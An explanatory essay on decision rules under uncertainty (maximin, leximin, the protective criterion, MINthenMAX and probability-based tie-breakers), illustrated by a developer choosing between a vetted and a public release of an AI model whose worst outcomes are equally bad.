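# Choosing between AI deployment options whose worst outcomes are equally bad: may probability break the tie?

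## What does it mean for two deployment options to have the same worst case?

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options whose consequences are uncertain. It picks the option whose worst possible payoff is highest. The mathematician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics around a close relative of the rule in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), and engineers, economists and operations researchers have since adopted maximin. When the leading options share the same worst payoff, maximin cannot choose between them. A company deciding how to release an AI model it has trained can face such a tie, because a narrow release and a broad one may both end in the same disaster. The question is whether the company may then prefer the option whose worst outcome is less probable, even if it knows the probabilities only roughly.

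### Options, states and payoffs

Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) starts with the example of someone who can either walk to an appointment or take a bus. If they walk, they will arrive a little late whatever the traffic. If they take the bus, they will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic.

The bus and the walk are the *options*. Light and heavy traffic are the *states of the world*: the facts outside the traveller's control that settle how each option turns out. A proper list of states covers every possibility, and no two of them can hold at once. An option and a state together fix an *outcome*, and the *payoff* is a number for how good or bad that outcome is for the person or body deciding. Bradley gives the traveller these payoffs:

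| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

The numbers don't have to represent money. Only their order matters for maximin, so any rescaling that keeps better outcomes above worse ones doesn't change the choice. For rules that take averages, the distances between the numbers matter too.

### Risk, ambiguity and complete ignorance

How the traveller should use the table depends on what they know about the traffic. Under *risk*, the decision maker knows the probabilities. The standard advice is to pick the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the bus has an expected payoff of −0.5 and the walk −1, so the bus is better. The bus remains better as long as the probability of heavy traffic is below two thirds.

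Under *ambiguity*, the decision maker does not know the probabilities, or knows them only within limits. *Complete ignorance* is the extreme case of knowing nothing about them. Bradley illustrates the difference with an urn borrowed from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an undisclosed mix. The probability of drawing red is one third, so a bet on red is a case of risk. The probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds, so a bet on black is a case of ambiguity. If none of the numbers had been disclosed, a bet on red or black would be made in complete ignorance.

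Authors draw these lines in different places, as Bradley warns, and some keep a separate category for people who know no frequencies but can still settle on a probability of their own. A developer about to release a new model will often be somewhere in the middle. It has test results and some experience with earlier models, but these may not be enough to support a single trustworthy probability.

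### The maximin rule

Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the rule, sums up its attitude to uncertainty in three words: "assume the worst". Formally, let X be the set of options, S the set of states, and v(x, s) the payoff of option x in state s. Maximin picks the option that achieves

max over x in X of [ min over s in S of v(x, s) ].

The inner step runs along the row for each option and finds its lowest payoff, which decision theorists call the option's *security level*. The outer step compares the security levels and takes the highest. In the traveller's table the bus has a security level of −2 and the walk −1, so maximin favours walking. A larger example from Sniedovich has three options and five states:

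| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Option 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Option 1 is chosen because it has the highest security level, 4. The same tutorial opens with a version of this table that differs only in option 3's payoff in state 3, which is 4 instead of 3. This change creates a *worst-case tie*, a choice in which the leading options have the same worst possible payoff. Options 1 and 3 now both have a security level of 4. Option 3 has a higher payoff than option 1 in three states and a lower payoff in one, but the outer step ignores these differences because the inner step has already reduced each row to a single number.

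Maximin ignores an option's payoffs other than the worst, and it ignores how probable each state is. Leximin, an extension of maximin, uses the other payoffs by going on to compare the second-worst and then the third-worst. Maximin leaves out probability deliberately. Sniedovich stresses that the rule is meant for problems in which all anyone knows about the true state is that it is on the list of possible states, with none counted as more likely than another. If that really is all the decision maker knows, there are no probabilities with which to break a tie.

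A tie under maximin can be read in two ways. Bradley adds a car to the traveller's options and medium traffic to the states, so that the car and the bus have the same worst payoff, and describes the two as equally good under maximin. On that reading, maximin requires indifference between them, so someone who strictly prefers the car is departing from the rule. On a looser reading, which is the only one that makes sense of breaking ties, maximin doesn't settle the choice between them, and the decision maker is free to use another criterion.

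### Release A and release B

Suppose a developer has a finished model and two plans for releasing it. Release A gives the model only to customer organisations whose identity and purposes the developer has checked. Release B gives it to everyone. Each plan ends either in a severe incident, with a payoff of −100, or in success, with a payoff of +10.

| | Severe incident | Success | Security level |
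|---|---|---|---|
| Release A (vetted customers) | −100 | +10 | −100 |
| Release B (everyone) | −100 | +10 | −100 |

This is the simplest kind of worst-case tie, and the example relies on two simplifications to produce it. First, it values both successful releases at +10, so the plans can differ only in how probable the incident is. In practice, a successful release to everyone would probably be worth more than one to a few customers. Second, the table has no row for withholding the model. If withholding it were certain to have a payoff of 0, that would be the maximin choice, and the tie between A and B would not matter. The example therefore applies to a developer who has already decided to release the model in some form, or who believes that withholding it could end just as badly.

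A third difficulty lies in the column headings. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose way of laying out decisions became standard, required states to be causally independent of the option chosen, as Bradley explains. "Severe incident" fails that test, since the choice of release may well affect whether an incident happens. A table that meets Savage's condition has to use facts about the model and its users that hold whichever plan goes ahead:

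| State of the world | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A flaw that causes a severe incident under either plan | −100 | −100 |
| 2. A flaw that only someone outside the vetted group would exploit | +10 | −100 |
| 3. A flaw that wide use would expose early and narrow use would not | −100 | +10 |
| 4. No serious flaw | +10 | +10 |

Both plans still have a security level of −100. But the longer table also shows where a difference in probability could come from. Release A ends in an incident in states 1 and 3, release B in states 1 and 2. State 1 counts equally against both, so A is the less probable way to disaster if state 2 is more probable than state 3, and B is if the reverse holds. Most people would guess that the vetted release is safer, and they may be right, but nothing in the payoffs guarantees it. (If state 3 were impossible, A would do at least as well as B in every state,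 and the developer could prefer it without estimating anything.)

The short table is more convenient, and we can keep it by using a format from causal decision theory that Bradley describes. For each option, the format lists how probable each state would be if the decision maker took that option. Here, q(A) is the probability of a severe incident under release A, and q(B) is its probability under release B. The two releases then have identical payoffs and differ only in q(A) and q(B).

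### Two meanings of "worst case"

The worst case of a plan can mean either the lowest payoff the plan could bring, which is −100 for both releases, or the lowest *expected* payoff across all the probability distributions that the decision maker regards as possible. Such a collection of distributions is called a *set of priors*.

Wald's own theory works with expected values. In one of Wald's examples, an inspector samples a factory lot with an unknown share of defective units, then accepts or rejects the whole lot. For any given share of defectives, an inspection procedure has an expected loss, averaged over the samples the inspector might draw. Wald adds the expected cost of the inspection and calls the total the procedure's "risk" (a different use of the word from the one above). The minimax procedure is the one whose largest risk, over all possible shares of defectives, is smallest. Wald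 therefore averages over the luck of the draw and assumes the worst only about the unknown share. Wald thought this generally reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution to work with. The payoff tables in Sniedovich involve no such averaging, although both rules are named after Wald.

If a severe incident has probability q, the expected payoff of either release is −100 × q + 10 × (1 − q), or 10 − 110q. Suppose that, on the developer's evidence, q(A) is between 1 and 2 per cent and q(B) is between 1 and 5 per cent. These figures, like the payoffs, are invented.

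| | Possible probability of an incident | Lowest payoff | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 1% to 2% | −100 | 7.8 |
| Release B | 1% to 5% | −100 | 4.5 |

The releases have the same lowest payoff but different lowest expected payoffs. Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected payoff over a set of priors, so someone who follows it has no tie to break and picks A. The same is true of two bets on Ellsberg's urn. A $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black can both pay nothing, so their lowest payoffs are equal. But the lowest expected payoff is a third of $100 for the red bet and zero for the black bet, because there may be no black balls.

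Two options can also have the same lowest expected payoff but different lowest payoffs. For example, a third plan, C, has a payoff of +10 if it succeeds, as before, but only −45 in its worst outcome, which has a probability of up to 10 per cent. Its lowest expected payoff is 4.5, the same as release B's, though its lowest payoff is far better. Maximin therefore ranks C above B, while maxmin expected utility ranks them equally.

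Under complete ignorance, the lowest payoff and the lowest expected payoff are equal. If the developer cannot exclude any probability, the set of priors includes one on which the incident is certain, and the lowest expected payoff of each release falls to −100. A tie on the lowest payoff is then also a tie on the lowest expected payoff. Once the evidence excludes some probabilities, two releases can tie on the lowest payoff without tying on the lowest expected payoff. They may still tie on both, as these releases would have if both ranges had topped out at 5 per cent. In this report, "worst-case tie" always means a tie on the lowest payoff.

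### Why release plans so often tie

Exact ties are more likely between release plans for a single model than between options with little in common. The plans all use the same trained system, with the same abilities and undiscovered faults, and differ mainly in who gets access and how closely the developer watches what they do with it. These differences affect how often something goes wrong much more than how bad it could get. If a model can help someone sabotage a water supply, a dishonest employee of a vetted customer or someone with a stolen password could get that help, and the damage will be the same however many other people have accounts.

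The way people score harm also produces ties. An organisation that sorts possible incidents into four or five severity levels, with one top level for everything catastrophic, will give the same payoff to quite different disasters. A finer scale would show that some of these disasters are only roughly equal in severity.

Some deployment options do have different worst outcomes. A version of the model that lacks the dangerous ability may have a milder worst outcome than the full version. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may have a worse one, since anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. In such cases, maximin is enough to choose between the options without a tie-breaker.

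When two options have equally bad worst outcomes, as releases A and B do, the *probability tie-breaker* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is less probable. This means choosing A if q(A) is lower than q(B), and B if q(A) is higher.

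## Which tie-breakers need no probabilities?

Maximin can be indifferent between two options even when one of them is plainly better. Suppose the developer choosing between releases A and B can rule out a flaw that only wide use would expose. Three states remain:

| State of the world | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that causes a severe incident under either plan | −100 | −100 |
| A flaw that only someone outside the vetted group would exploit | +10 | −100 |
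| No serious flaw | +10 | +10 |

Release A *weakly dominates* release B, meaning A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every state and better in at least one. But both releases have a security level of −100, so maximin ranks them equally.

Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, give an example about assigning five tasks to five workers. Each worker scores every task from 0 to 1, and the maximin rule selects the assignment with the highest minimum score. One assignment gives the workers scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Another gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The second weakly dominates the first, since two workers score higher and none scores lower, yet both are optimal under maximin. Fortemps and Pirlot add that a uniquely optimal maximin choice is never weakly dominated. Maximin therefore permits weakly dominated choices only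 when options tie, so a tie-breaker can rule them out without overruling maximin.

Some theorists don't think maximin needs repair. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) distinguish rational choice, which seeks the best action, from cautious choice, which only tries to avoid disastrous outcomes. They accept that, with infinitely many states, maximin can rank two options equally even though one has a higher payoff in every state. This happens when the payoffs of both come arbitrarily close to the same lower bound. They also point out that maximin never requires anyone to take the inferior option, because whenever it permits an option, it also permits any option that weakly dominates that one.

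This reply explains why a cautious person might not care how good the good outcomes are. It is much less convincing for releases A and B, because A avoids a disaster in the middle state. Someone whose only aim is to avoid disaster would still have a reason to choose A.

### Leximin

*Leximin* compares the options' worst payoffs, then their second-worst, and so on until it reaches a difference, and picks the option with the higher payoff there. In the table above, release A's payoffs from worst to best are −100, +10 and +10, and release B's are −100, −100 and +10. A's second-worst payoff is higher, so leximin picks A. The rule can also be applied by counting the states in which each option has the worst payoff and picking the option with fewer. If the counts are equal, the comparison moves up to the next payoff level.

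The economist Eric Maskin worked out which principles lead to this rule. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, proved that leximin is the only rule that meets all of these conditions, provided the payoff scale has infinitely many levels:

- It puts all options in a single consistent order.
- It never selects an option that another available option weakly dominates.
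- The names of the states and options make no difference.
- Adding a state in which every option pays the same makes no difference.
- Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the distances between them.
- In at least one decision, it rejects an option in favour of another whose best payoff is lower.

Maskin calls the last condition "weak pessimism". Without it, the other conditions would also allow the reverse of leximin, which starts from the best payoff and works down.

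The proviso about payoff levels matters for an organisation that sorts incidents into four or five grades of severity. Maskin constructs a rule for a three-level scale that agrees with leximin almost everywhere but ranks (low, high, high) above (middle, middle, middle). The rule meets every condition on the list, even though the option it ranks higher has the lower worst payoff. Maskin has to add a condition about duplicate states to exclude such rules on a short scale.

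### The protective criterion

Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, compared leximin with a more reserved rule. The *protective criterion* sets aside every state in which two options pay the same and applies maximin to the states that are left. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) give the exact definition in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice under Uncertainty*. If D is the set of states in which x and y have different payoffs, x is better than y when

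min over s in D of v(x, s) > min over s in D of v(y, s).

They illustrate it with options that pay different amounts in four states. I have labelled them x, y and z here:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 30 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| y | 30 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| z | 30 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

All three options have a worst payoff of 10. Options x and y differ only in states 2 and 4, where the lowest payoff is 50 for x and 40 for y, so the protective criterion ranks x above y. Options x and z differ in states 2, 3 and 4, and each has a payoff of 10 in at least one of those states, so the criterion leaves them tied. Leximin ranks x above z because x has a payoff of 10 in one state and z has it in two.

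Fortemps and Pirlot show that the same rule has emerged in several fields under different names. The operations researcher Behringer justified one version by saying that it gives "no reason for regret". In this version, x is better than y if x has a better outcome than y in some state j, and if, in every state where x has a worse outcome than y, x's outcome is still better than y's in state j. Someone who chooses x may end up worse off than if they had chosen y, but even then they are better off than y would have left them in state j.

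The protective criterion picks release A in the three-state table, where the releases differ only in the middle state. If the flaw that wide use would expose is possible after all, each release ends in disaster in a state where the other succeeds, and the criterion leaves them tied. When it does break a worst-case tie, the winner has the worst outcome only in states where the loser has it too. The winner's worst outcome is therefore never more probable than the loser's, whatever the probabilities of the states. This is useful when the developer knows those probabilities only as ranges.

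### The best worst payoff, then the best maximum

A third approach, *MINthenMAX*, picks the option with the best worst payoff and breaks ties in favour of the option with the best maximum payoff. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, motivates it with two people who are trying to meet on a street with four possible meeting places. The first will go to one end of the street, but the second doesn't know which end and so could miss them anywhere. Maximin therefore ranks going to an end and waiting in the middle equally, even though they can't meet in the middle. Under MINthenMAX, the second person goes to whichever end they would rather meet at.

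Nehama derives the MINthenMAX rule from three conditions. An option whose outcome is at least as good as another's in every state must rank at least as high (monotonicity). Renaming the states must not change the ranking (symmetry). Splitting a state in two must not change the ranking if every option has the same outcome in both parts. Any rule that meets all three conditions can use only the best and worst outcomes of each option. Among those rules that also preserve maximin's strict preferences, MINthenMAX breaks the most ties.

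*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) reaches a similar result for people who can list the possible outcomes of each action but not the states that produce them. Its main condition is that if every outcome of one action is at least as good as every outcome of another, adding the same extra outcome to both must not reverse their ranking. Combined with a requirement that choices from larger and smaller sets of options be consistent, this again means that only an action's best and worst outcomes can affect the choice.

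MINthenMAX is a poor fix for the defect that started this discussion. Releases A and B have the same worst payoff and the same best payoff, so it leaves them tied even in the three-state table, where A weakly dominates B. It also ignores every payoff between the worst and the best, so it ranks an option with payoffs of −100, 0, 0, 0 and 20 above one with payoffs of −100, 19, 19, 19 and 19.

Still, there is a case for breaking the tie by choosing the option with the better best case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) worries in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating the worst case can mean giving up large benefits, or "miracles". When the worst payoffs are equal, a developer can pursue those benefits without making the worst case any worse.

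MINthenMAX can oppose the probability tie-breaker. Suppose a successful release to everyone is worth +20 instead of +10, and the probability of a severe incident is 1 per cent under release A and 5 per cent under release B. MINthenMAX picks B for its higher maximum, while the probability tie-breaker picks A. The expected payoffs are 8.9 for A and 14 for B, so here the upside is worth the extra danger. But MINthenMAX would still pick B if its probability of a severe incident were 50 per cent and its expected payoff −40. Neither tie-breaker weighs the size of the benefit against the added probability of disaster.

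### How leximin counts states

Leximin has a different problem: its answer can depend on how finely someone describes the world. To see this, go back to the case in which both kinds of flaw are possible, and leave out the states in which the two releases pay the same. Now suppose an analyst divides the outsiders who might exploit a flaw into criminals and hostile governments:

| State of the world | Release A | Release B |
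|---|---|---|
| A flaw that wide use would expose early | −100 | +10 |
| A flaw that a criminal outsider would exploit | +10 | −100 |
| A flaw that a hostile government would exploit | +10 | −100 |

From worst to best, A's outcomes are −100, +10 and +10, and B's are −100, −100 and +10, so leximin ranks A higher. But A's outcome is the same in both of the last two states, and so is B's, so the analyst could just as well merge those states into "a flaw that an outsider would exploit". A's outcomes are then −100 and +10, B's are +10 and −100, and leximin ranks them equally. If the analyst kept that merged state and divided the first one, into flaws that wide use would expose within days and within months, leximin would rank B higher. The ranking changes even though the releases and the dangers are the same in all three tables.

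Maskin's condition of "deletion of repetitious states" rules this out. It requires the choice to stay the same when someone removes a state that duplicates another, and Maskin regards it as the condition that best captures complete ignorance. A person who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think an event matters more when the list describes it in more detail. Leximin meets only a weakened version, which Maskin uses to deal with short payoff scales. That version applies only when no two options share a payoff level, so it never covers a worst-case tie.

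The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz had already made this idea central to their account of ignorance. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972, reprinted 1977), they do not presuppose a fixed list of states. They contrast this with subjective probability theory, in which the only way to express complete ignorance is to give every state the same probability.

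Leximin implicitly reintroduces those equal probabilities. When it breaks a worst-case tie by counting the worst states, it chooses the same option as the probability tie-breaker would if all the listed states were equally probable. If there are n equally probable states and an option has its worst outcome in k of them, the probability of that outcome is k/n, so the option with the smaller k also has the smaller probability. In the three-state table, the implied probabilities of disaster are one third for A and two thirds for B. After the merger, both are one half.

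Some authors make that assumption openly. Sinn (1980) argues that under complete ignorance it is wise to give each of n states a probability of 1/n, while Sunstein calls the principle behind this "essentially arbitrary". Stating the assumption openly at least lets others dispute it. But the resulting ranking depends on how the states are listed, just as leximin's does, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson illustrates. Suppose one option pays 8 and 2 in two states and another pays 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, their expected payoffs are 5 and 4. Splitting the second state in two, with all three states equally likely, changes the expected payoffs to 4 and 5, which reverses the ranking.

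### Dominance or indifference to duplicates

A theorem by Arrow and Hurwicz makes it difficult for a rule to both respect weak dominance and ignore duplicate states. They proved that a rule that ranks options consistently, respects monotonicity and symmetry, and ignores duplicate states can use only each option's best and worst payoffs.

The two releases illustrate a short proof that Richard Pettigrew gives in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). A pays (−100, 10, 10) and B pays (10, −100, −100). Merging the duplicate states makes A and B rank equally. By symmetry, B also ranks equally with an option that pays (−100, −100, 10), so an option with one disastrous state ranks equally with one that has two. By monotonicity, any option that pays (−100, x, 10), with x between −100 and 10, must rank between A and (−100, −100, 10). Since those two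 rank equally, it must rank equally with both, so the middle payoff has no influence.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turns this into an impossibility theorem. Keep A and B as they are and add an option C that pays (10, 10, −100):

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| C | 10 | 10 | −100 |

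When A and B are the only options, states 2 and 3 are duplicates, so A and B are equal. A and C are equal by symmetry, since swapping states 1 and 3 turns one into the other. If equality is transitive, B and C must also be equal, but C weakly dominates B. The proof also assumes that adding an option doesn't change how two others compare, so Gustafsson can apply the pairwise verdicts to the set of three.

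Each rule avoids the contradiction by giving up something:

| Rule | Always prefers a weakly dominant option | Ignores duplicate states | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protective criterion | Yes | Yes | No |
| MINthenMAX | No | Yes | Yes |

The protective criterion ranks A equally with both B and C, yet it prefers C to B. Even so, its strict preferences never run in a circle, so a finite set of options always contains one that no other beats. One could also read its ties as a lack of any verdict, in which case A's ties with B and C would not imply that B and C are equal. Gustafsson objects that this reading makes little sense for A and C. They differ only in which state brings the bad payoff, so any advantage of one is exactly matched by an advantage of the other.

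Gustafsson would rather give up indifference to duplicate states. On this view, dependence on the list of states is a problem for every plausible rule under ignorance, not just for assigning equal probabilities. The rules need a principled way to draw up the list. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but concedes that this would probably increase the number of states enormously.

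A developer with some evidence about probabilities can also avoid the problem by rejecting symmetry. Schwarz, discussing the same conditions, calls symmetry "obviously absurd" for an agent who has probabilities. If a flaw that wide use would expose is less probable than one that an outsider would exploit, the developer has no reason to treat the two states as interchangeable. Duplicate states are then not a problem either, because splitting a state also splits its probability. If an outsider has a 3 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw, the developer can divide that into 2 per cent for criminals and 1 per cent for hostile governments, and the probability of a severe incident under release B is still 3 per cent.

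## How does choosing the less probable worst outcome work when probabilities are known?

A developer who knows how probable a severe incident is under each release can break a worst-case tie without counting states. Suppose a severe incident is the worst outcome under both releases, with a payoff of −100, and its probability is 1 per cent under release A and 4 per cent under release B. The probability tie-breaker picks A because its worst outcome is less probable.

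### The rule as a procedure

Written out in full, maximin with the probability tie-breaker has three steps:

1. Find each option's worst payoff, ignoring outcomes with a probability of zero.
2. Keep the options whose worst payoff is highest. If only one remains, choose it.
3. If several remain, choose the one whose worst payoff is least probable.

Lahiri (2022), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Probabilistic Max-Min Extended Choice Correspondence*, studies a version of this rule in which the decision maker ranks the options in each state and compares their worst ranks instead of their worst payoffs. In Lahiri's simplest example, x is better than y in a state with a probability of 1 per cent, and y is better in a state with a probability of 99 per cent. Each option comes last in one of the states, so they tie under maximin. The tie-breaker picks y because it is less likely to come last.

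Another of Lahiri's examples shows why step 2 has to come before step 3. Option x has a 1 per cent probability of coming last out of three options. Option y's worst rank is second, which has a probability of 2 per cent. Someone who skipped step 2 would compare 1 per cent with 2 per cent and choose x, even though x's worst case is worse than y's.

Lahiri proves that only this rule meets a certain list of conditions. Some are hard to dispute, such as the condition that an option ranked first in every state must be the only one chosen. But others refer directly to the probability of the worst rank. Anyone who doubts that this probability should break ties will also doubt those conditions, so the proof does little to justify the rule.

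Ranks also don't show how bad the outcomes are. In Lahiri's example, a hotel guest must choose a room with air conditioning, an air cooler or a ceiling fan before knowing the weather. Three kinds of weather are equally probable and each room ranks last in one of them, so the rule leaves all three rooms tied. Yet on a hot, dry night the fan room is worth 3,500 rupees less to the guest than its price, while the air-conditioned room is worth at least 100 rupees more than its price in any weather. If the rule uses payoffs instead of ranks, step 2 picks the air-conditioned room without a tie.

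### Going on to the second-worst outcome

Step 3 can also end in a tie. Suppose two plans each have a 1 per cent probability of −100. The first otherwise yields +10. The second has a 50 per cent probability of −50 and a 49 per cent probability of +10. The first is plainly better, but the three steps rank them equally.

The natural extension is to compare the probabilities of the second-worst payoff, then the third-worst, and so on. This is *upward lexicographic dominance*. List every payoff that at least one of the two options could bring, from the worst, v₁, to the best, vₙ. Let pₖ be the probability that option x pays vₖ, and rₖ the probability that option y does. Then x ranks above y if

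pₖ < rₖ at the first k for which pₖ and rₖ differ.

In the example, both plans are equally likely to result in −100. The first has no chance of −50 and the second has a 50 per cent chance, so the first ranks higher.

This comparison also makes a separate maximin test unnecessary. If y's worst possible outcome is −100 and x's is −50, x is chosen at the first step because its probability of −100 is zero. Leximin is the special case in which all states are equally probable.

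### Why so many theories agree about A and B

The best argument for choosing A is that A stochastically dominates B. At every payoff level, A is at least as likely as B to reach that level, and at one level it is more likely:

| | Probability of at least −100 | Probability of at least +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Release A | 100% | 99% |
| Release B | 100% | 96% |

The same holds for any two options that share the same two possible payoffs. The option less likely to yield the worst payoff must be more likely to yield the best one, so it stochastically dominates the other.

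Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives an argument for rejecting dominated options that we can apply to the releases. Imagine 100 equally probable states, with an incident in one of them under A and in four under B. If the developer cares only about payoffs and their probabilities, it doesn't matter which states the incidents occur in, and we can rearrange them so that A's one bad state is also bad under B. A then does as well as B in 97 states and better in three, so it weakly dominates B. Someone who rejects weakly dominated options and doesn't mind which state a payoff comes in therefore has to reject B.

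Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice, in philosophy or economics, that violates stochastic dominance. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose under risk, allowed violations, and Tarsney names this as a main reason a revised version replaced it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that both the revised version and expected utility theory imply dominance. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) treats people's choices of dominated options as errors, not as signs of their attitude to risk or ambiguity.

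Maximin on its own permits the developer to choose B, which makes it an awkward exception. The tie-breaker forbids that choice, and its extended form, upward lexicographic dominance, never picks a stochastically dominated option. If x stochastically dominates y, then x has the lower probability at the lowest payoff where their probabilities differ, and upward lexicographic dominance decides between them at that payoff.

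A also has the higher expected payoff, at 8.9 compared with 5.6 for B. But to use the argument from dominance, the developer only has to know that an incident is worse than a success and is less probable under A. The argument would still favour A if the incident had a payoff of −1,000,000, or if the developer had no idea how to put a number on it.

### When success is worth more under B

The argument assumes for simplicity that both releases are worth +10 if they succeed. If B's success is worth s instead, its expected payoff is 0.96s − 4, which exceeds A's 8.9 when s is above about 13.4.

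| Payoff if B succeeds | Expected payoff of B | Does A stochastically dominate B? | Higher expected payoff | Probability tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 5.6 | Yes | A | A |
| +12 | 7.5 | No | A | A |
| +20 | 15.2 | No | B | A |
| +100 | 92 | No | B | A |

When s is +12, A no longer dominates B, because only B can yield more than +10. Choosing A is still well supported, since A is both safer and better on average. When s is above 13.4, A is still safer but B is better on average, and the tie-breaker selects A however large s becomes.

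Choosing A when s is +20 can be reasonable. Tarsney points out that an expected utility maximiser can prefer either of two options as long as neither dominates the other, because the theory leaves open how much weight they give each payoff. With s at +20, A has the higher expected payoff if the incident is worse than −310. A developer who feels sure that A is right may have been too optimistic in scoring the incident at −100.

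This defence gets weaker as the two probabilities approach each other. If the probability of an incident were 1 per cent under A and 1.0001 per cent under B, the tie-breaker would still pick A. For A to have the higher expected payoff, the incident would have to score below about −9.9 million. No finite score would justify this choice in every such case, which is the basis for the objection that the rule violates continuity.

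Tarsney also shows that stochastic dominance can favor the release whose worst outcome is more probable. Suppose the developer judges each release by the total value in the world afterwards. That total is the release's own payoff plus a *background payoff* that doesn't depend on the choice. If the developer is uncertain enough about the background payoff, and its extreme values are not too improbable, the release with the higher expected payoff stochastically dominates the other.

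With B's success worth +20, the background payoff doesn't have to vary enormously for B to dominate A. It is enough if the payoff follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, and has an even chance of being more than 45 points from the centre. The total is then less likely to fall below any given level under B than under A. Neither release has a worst possible total any more, so there is no worst-case tie to break. This reasoning applies only to a decision maker who counts value in the world at large. A company that looks only at its own gains and losses may face much less background uncertainty.

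### When a third outcome is nearly as bad

The tie-breaker does worse when there are more than two outcomes. Consider two further plans:

| | Probability of −100 | Probability of −90 | Probability of +10 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release D | 1% | 99% | 0% | −90.1 |
| Release E | 2% | 0% | 98% | 7.8 |

Release D is certain to end in disaster, usually at −90 and occasionally at −100, while Release E almost always succeeds. The tie-breaker picks D because its probability of −100 is one percentage point lower. Upward lexicographic dominance also picks D, since it stops at the first difference and never reaches the −90.

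Stochastic dominance doesn't rule out choosing D, because D has a 99 per cent probability of a payoff of at least −90, against 98 per cent for E. But D would have the higher expected payoff only if the worst outcome were below −9,890, more than a hundred times as bad as −90. In the table the worst outcome is −100, only a little worse than −90, so choosing D is very hard to defend.

### Putting ruin first

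Economists have proposed several rules for investors who fear ruin, and John Chipman's is the closest to the probability tie-breaker. An investor following it chooses the option with the lowest probability of ruin and, if several options tie, the one among them with the highest expected wealth. Blume and colleagues express the rule with two scores for each outcome. The first score is 0 for ruin and 1 for anything else, so its expected value is the probability of avoiding ruin. The second is −1 for ruin and rises with wealth for the other outcomes. The investor compares options by the expected value of the first score, and uses the expected value of the second only if the first is equal.

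When ruin means the worst payoff, Chipman's rule and upward lexicographic dominance both start by comparing the probability of ruin, but they can disagree when those probabilities are equal. Suppose two plans each have a 1 per cent probability of −100. The first otherwise pays 0. The second has a 98 per cent probability of +20 and a 1 per cent probability of −5. Upward lexicographic dominance picks the first plan because it has no chance of −5. Chipman's rule picks the second because its expected payoff is higher, at 18.55 instead of −1. Comparing expected payoffs at this second step is more sensible, since someone with a special fear of ruin has no obvious reason to fear a loss of 5 in the same way.

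Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive essentially the same rule for AI systems that must put safety first. Their key assumption is that any chance of the unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every option with no such chance. They also assume most of the usual conditions of expected utility theory, but not continuity, which the key assumption contradicts.

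Releases A and B show how the rule follows. Both have at least a 1 per cent probability of an incident. With that shared part set aside, A is certain to succeed, while B still has about a 3 per cent probability of an incident. By the safety assumption, A's remainder is better, however valuable success under B would be. Under another of the conditions, independence, adding the same chance of an incident back to both sides doesn't change the ranking, so A is better overall. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that such a rule might suit a requirement like keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running it safely. They concede that it fits only goals that can't be traded off against each other, which may be uncommon in practice. Bostrom's maxipok gives one kind of outcome a similar priority, by maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

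Chipman's rule has the same trouble with releases D and E if only −100 counts as ruin. A broader definition of ruin fixes this. A. D. Roy's *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, July 1952) takes this approach, with a rule that minimises the probability of ending up below a chosen disaster level. If that level is 0, the rule picks E, because D is certain to end below it and E has only a 2 per cent probability of doing so.

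Roy's rule doesn't require the options to have equally bad worst cases, or to have worst cases at all. Suppose an investor sets the disaster level at a return of −1 per cent, and returns follow a normal distribution, which has no lowest value. One portfolio has an expected return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 7 per cent. Its expected return is one standard deviation above the disaster level, so the probability of disaster is about 16 per cent. Another has an expected return of 9 per cent and a standard deviation of 12.5 per cent. Its expected return is only 0.8 standard deviations above the disaster level, so the probability is about 21 per cent. Roy's rule picks the first portfolio because disaster is less probable.

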